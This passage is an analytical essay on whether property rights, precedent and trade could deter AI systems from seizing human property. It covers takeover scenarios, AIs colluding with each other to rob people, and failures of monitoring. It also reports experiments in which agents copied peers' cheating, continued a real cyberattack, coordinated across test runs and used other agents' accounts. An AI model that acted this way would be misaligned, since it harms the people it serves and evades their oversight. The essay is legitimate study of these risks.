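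A threat can fail even there if obedience doesn't protect the AI. Under present law, a company may delete or retrain its AI system whenever it likes. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects to be shut down, so threatening it with a further penalty adds little. Suppose an AI gets the lawful ruler's payoff of 6 only if its owner doesn't replace it, and replacement is 50 per cent likely. Obedience is then worth 3 to the AI, and the chance of a joint challenge has to be 75 per cent to deter it from transgressing.

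AI systems on the people's side could monitor what people can't follow. If they raised the share of breaches noticed from 40 to 80 per cent, people and their AI allies would have to act together on only five in eight of those. But these allies should not all be copies of one model. Five monitors that each catch 60 per cent of breaches would together catch about 99 per cent if their misses were independent, but only 60 per cent if they all missed the same breaches.

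People's AI allies would also be the obvious ones to bribe. An AI that seized human property could share it with other AIs, which would put them in the same position as the merchants when the ruler robbed the landowners. Whether they would side with people then depends on what they expect to lose later by acquiescing. The same is true if people have no power left and rely on AI systems to police one another.

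### One law for people and machines

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued in a blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a good law with them. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most chose weak and short-lived ones. Hanson compared choosing robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mainly needs neighbours who respect his property. If robots far more capable than people used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

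But this does not explain why the robots would keep including the retirees. Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, had assumed that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were. She partly changed her mind after considering how law holds a majority together. In her account, a very large group commits in advance to defend whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a powerless minority must first recruit a majority, and each person he approaches has good reason to report him. If he succeeds, the looters are left in a smaller group that has just shown it will loot, and each of them may be in the next minority it robs.

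Neither obstacle depends on human nature. But Grace admitted that compassion and conformity may be much of what restrains people, and that machines may lack both. She suggested looking at people most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that they usually fare better than they would without law, but she had not studied this closely.

She also saw that the protection could fail if an obvious line separates the minority from everyone else and no similar line divides the rest. The looters can then stop at that line, and all of them know it, so the line becomes a focal point for robbery. People would therefore be safer among many different kinds of robots, including mixtures of human and machine, than with two clearly separate groups under separate laws.

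### What an AI would risk by joining in

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He asks why the other 49 American states don't divide up Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war. He grants that affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but thinks the larger part is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. His historical example is Russia after 1918, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and took farmers' crops. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole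 decline.

Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals of their own should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. They would then have something to lose if property stopped being secure. He argues that even if people had no useful work left to do and lived entirely on rents and dividends, robbing them would weaken a system the AIs rely on.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an AI that joins in robbing humans gains 2 once. With probability *p*, the precedent spreads to the AI itself, which then loses 6 in every later period. If its discount factor is δ, it holds back only if

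6*p*δ/(1 − δ) > 2.

| Chance that the precedent spreads to the AI (*p*) | Discount factor above which it holds back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 |

The first row shows the merchants' choice under Weingast's trigger strategy, where taking the bribe would certainly end their own protection. The disagreement between Assadi and his critics is mostly about how far down the table an AI's choice would fall.

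The probability *p* must be the extra risk created by robbing humans. Suppose an AI estimates a 30 per cent chance that later AIs will rob it anyway, and a 35 per cent chance if it helps to rob humans. Then *p* is only 0.05, and the AI needs a discount factor above 0.87 to be deterred.

The size of the gain matters as much. If humans own nearly everything and the gain is 20 instead of 2, an AI with a *p* of 0.1 needs a discount factor of 0.97. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property anyway, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. The temptation would then shrink as the AIs grew richer, so the danger would be in the early years, when they are already strong and people still own most things.

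An AI that expects to be switched off soon has little reason to care about precedent. If it has a 50% chance of being switched off before each new period, its discount factor is at most 0.5 and it holds back only if *p* is above 1/3. This is a reason to let an AI keep its savings after newer models replace it.

The formula also assumes that the AI's own choice decides whether the robbery happens. If a thousand others will rob humans whatever it does, they will set the precedent anyway, and the AI only gives up 2 by refraining. Its position is then like that of a single merchant in a large crowd. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, raised the related worry that even if no AI has a good reason to start, each might have a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, and after the first robbery the rest would have less reason to refrain. With 139 such AIs, a first robbery is more likely than not.

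Assadi replied that AIs might police each other to protect the system. He compared this to how the United States should have policed settlers who invaded the land of the Cherokees, with whom it had treaties. Filan pointed out that President Andrew Jackson sided with the settlers, and it is hard to see how the country could have policed him. Policing works only as well as the threat that restrains the strongest member of the system, which is the problem with enforcers that Weingast started from.

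### Where the robbery could stop

Precedent protects people only if the AIs could not abandon the existing rule and safely settle on a new one. Assadi considers three rules they might adopt instead.

In the first scenario, a single superintelligent AI owns everything. It would have nobody to coordinate with and no reason to fear a precedent, and Assadi concedes that his proposal would not help. He thinks this outcome would require AI to improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of computer chips. He puts the chance of that at 5 to 10 per cent, though he calls the data behind the estimate extremely noisy. He expects AI skills to stay uneven enough that AIs and people will work together for a long time, but his evidence was that the best AIs of early 2026 struggled to book a flight, and such evidence goes out of date quickly.

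Under the second possible rule, only those with superhuman skill at coordinating would have property. Assadi answers that big differences in skill don't usually lead to robbery within one legal system. Amazon uses contracts and software that a beach ice cream seller could never follow, but it doesn't take his ice cream. Even conquerors have often left the conquered some of their property. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. The worst case he knows is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. But the police and courts also protect the ice cream seller, and they may do more to keep him safe than Amazon's fear of setting a precedent.

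The third rule gives property to AIs and not to humans, solely because they are AIs. Assadi thinks most natural dividing lines never lead to war, and that mixed alliances of people and AIs are just as likely as a split between the two. He expects that split to become dangerous if the law establishes it by making every AI someone's property. All AIs would then share a grievance, and he notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing.

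In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested a fourth line, between those who produce something and those who produce nothing. AIs that still did useful work could cut humans off without feeling threatened. Assadi answered that every AI will be obsolete one day. If each generation of models is better than the last, older models may be useful now but will want to keep their savings when they no longer are, so a rule that the useless may be robbed threatens them too. They might even strike. If the best AIs did 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones did 40, the best AIs could lose the cooperation of the rest by robbing humans. Filan replied that the best AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which human conquerors have never been able to do.

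Filan's most awkward example was farming. By Assadi's reasoning, people who expect AIs to surpass them should stop killing pigs in order to set a better precedent. Hardly anyone does so for that reason, and Filan believed that even most people who work on AI risk eat meat. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about their successors, whereas AIs could not avoid thinking about theirs. Both differences are real, but the people Filan had in mind think about their successors as part of their work, and this seems to have changed few of their diets. That favours a low *p*.

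Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. So even by his estimate, the proposal would remove only about half the risk.

### Whether AIs could trust each other and still rob people

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, put *p* close to zero. They think one AI may well get so far ahead that it has no rivals, or that several may build a joint successor to pursue all their goals. If many AIs remain, they could respect each other's property and still take ours. Taking from humans need not make an AI seem untrustworthy to other AIs, just as collecting eggs from his hens doesn't make a farmer seem likely to steal a neighbour's wallet.

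They add that AIs could check each other in ways people can't. One might inspect another's workings to see whether it was honest, or redesign itself so that others could understand its workings. Two AIs could oversee the building of a third that both trusted to enforce a deal. People would be left out because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

Assadi doubts that such inspection will be good enough. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, are opaque even to themselves, and sharing the numbers that make one up doesn't reveal what it will do. He thinks one side could hide a back door in the jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, or that the weaker side might be unable to inspect it. Opacity is one of two obstacles he takes from bargaining theory, and the other is commitment, since an AI that is honest today may not be able to bind what it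 later becomes. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do but still to predict each other largely from past behaviour, so a record of robbing humans would count against an AI.

Even imperfect inspection could weaken this argument. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a partner willing to rob humans would rob it too, and has a test that judges such partners correctly 95 times in 100. If the partner passes, the chance drops to about 0.6 per cent, and the discount factor the AI needs in order to hold back rises from 0.77 to 0.98. Assadi has a better reply in his A, B and C models, which is that an AI can inspect its current partners, but the ones most likely to rob it are successors that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that today's AIs would design those successors to spare AIs.

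Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. The humans living there would end up in charge, though nobody could say when or how. This is a good argument that people will not go on owning nearly everything, which Assadi accepts, but a weaker argument that they would lose everything. He expects the property to change hands through wages and investment, which could leave people rich, whereas nothing in the story protects even a small share for the mice.

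### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein reach a similar proposal by another route, which doesn't depend on precedent. Their game has two players, people and AIs. To attack means trying to disable the other side for good, so for people it includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. People's payoffs come first:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
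| **People leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and both end up with 1,000.

A law that merely protected AIs from deletion would be an unreliable remedy, because it transfers value from one side to the other. It could work with these numbers, since people could exploit the AIs but leave them 1,500, more than the AIs would get by fighting, and keep 3,500 themselves. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AIs the 1,000 they need would leave people with 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also have to believe that people would keep a promise that requires them to keep giving up value.

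Trade makes both sides better off, so the promise is easier to believe. Suppose AIs can make binding contracts, and each exchange, say of computing time for a new vaccine, is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Courts can enforce thousands of small contracts like these, but they could not enforce a single contract not to fight, because the winner would control the courts.

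This calculation leaves out discounting. With discounting, even an endless series of exchanges may be worth less than 5,000, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only mean that the two sides need more exchanges. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which reaches 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If both sides value next year at 90 per cent of this year, one exchange a day is worth about 10,400 in total, but one a week is worth only about 1,500. The trade therefore has to be frequent or valuable, as it probably would be in an economy full of AIs.

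Even then, peace is only one of two equilibria. If each side expects the other to attack, both still attack, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt like the one between landowners and merchants. When peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side does better by trading if it thinks there is at least a 1/6 chance that the other will too. When trade is worth 6,000, that chance must be at least 1/2. Citing Hadfield and Weingast's model, Salib and Goldstein see law as the focal point that could coordinate these expectations. By publicly granting AIs contract rights, people would show that they intend to trade.

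The AIs hold back here because a war would be destructive and would deprive them of human work. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would win half the time. Each side can then expect 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, and prefers any peaceful split that gives it more. If the AIs would win 95 times in 100, they can expect 76 per cent and people can expect 4. Peace is still possible, but it may leave people with anything from 4 to 24 per cent.

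Human work could stay valuable to AIs for a surprisingly long time. If an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000 and it would need an hour to clean its servers, it gains by paying a person $900 to do the job, even if the person takes all week. But if the land and energy that sustain the person for that week are worth $2,000 to the AI, it gains more by taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in that case, and that it also fails against a high-power AI. They would therefore withhold some rights, including any right of AIs to copy or improve themselves freely, because a sudden shift in power could lead one side to strike first.

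Trade stops protecting people when their work is worth less than the resources they use. Precedent could still protect them after that, as long as the AIs remain numerous, unequal and unsure of each other.

### Whether AI agents check one another

All of this is theory about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Experiments on current AI agents can at least test whether they notice each other's failures and respond to them.

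In *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement and Compliance Behaviors* (2020), an early study by Raphael Köster, Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues, the agents were simple programs that learned by trial and error to gather berries. One kind of berry was slowly poisonous. A rule forbade eating that kind, and agents could punish those that did. They learned to enforce and obey the rule better when a second, pointless rule also banned a harmless berry, because it gave them more practice at enforcement. But the researchers rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the study can't show whether agents would punish when doing so left them worse off.

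Modern agents run on language models and can read a rule instead of learning it by trial and error. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. It used five Claude models from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

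In the teams, a manager split the work among eight coders who could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's, which meant missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

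Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only 4 points. This explanation fitted the news task less well and held consistently there for only one model.

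The team also tested remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 32. The specification alone added 15 points, but it did not make agents test more or find more harm.

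An agent with sole responsibility for safety acted, while eight agents that were all responsible for it mostly did not. This resembles the difference between an official whose signature the ruler needs and a merchant in a crowd. The result also suggests that publishing a standard is not enough to make anyone look for breaches. But these agents shared a goal, none of them gained by breaking a rule, and the safety lead corrected mistakes without punishing anybody. The experiment is therefore good evidence about detection but provides little evidence about whether an AI would confront a stronger one.

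Other evidence suggests that agents copy misconduct as well as overlook it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven models by sending an agent a scripted message from a peer partway through a task. A peer that admitted cheating could make the agent more likely to cheat and to pass on the peer's excuse, while an honest peer could make cheating less likely. The messages had no effect on agents that had already decided whether to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that reasoned it should continue a real cyberattack because its peers were doing the same. It also describes how copies of Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking exercise used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

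These cases support part of Assadi's argument, since one agent's breach did make others more likely to follow. But the argument also depends on agents foreseeing that danger and stopping the first offender, whereas in the real attack the agent took its peers' conduct as permission.

Researchers have begun to design systems in which agents have a reason to object to violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for a limited reward under stated rules, such as a ban on toxic posts, and can report each other. In the simplest version, the system removes any agent that another reports, and the removed agent earns nothing more. The punishment is severe and the reporter loses nothing by reporting, but agents can also gain from false reports. If three agents share a reward of 90 equally, each gets 30, and removing an innocent rival raises the others' shares to 45. Weingast's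 game removes this temptation because challengers give up some of their own payoff. The 2026 paper goes on to explore more robust mechanisms.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something closer to Hadfield and Weingast's boycott. An agent that sees a breach reports it. Once someone has verified the report, every agent that deals with the offender limits what the offender may do, in proportion to the breach, and restores its standing when it has made amends. The model is Cephu, a hunter among the Mbuti of central Africa, who cheated his band during a hunt. Even the band's lowest-ranking members could shame him until he made his peace with them. As the paper acknowledges, it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents would change an AI's later conduct, but a loss of standing could restrain an agent that didn't care what others thought of it. Cephu gave in partly because his own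 few families were too small a group to hunt with nets. A loss of standing would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from the other agents.
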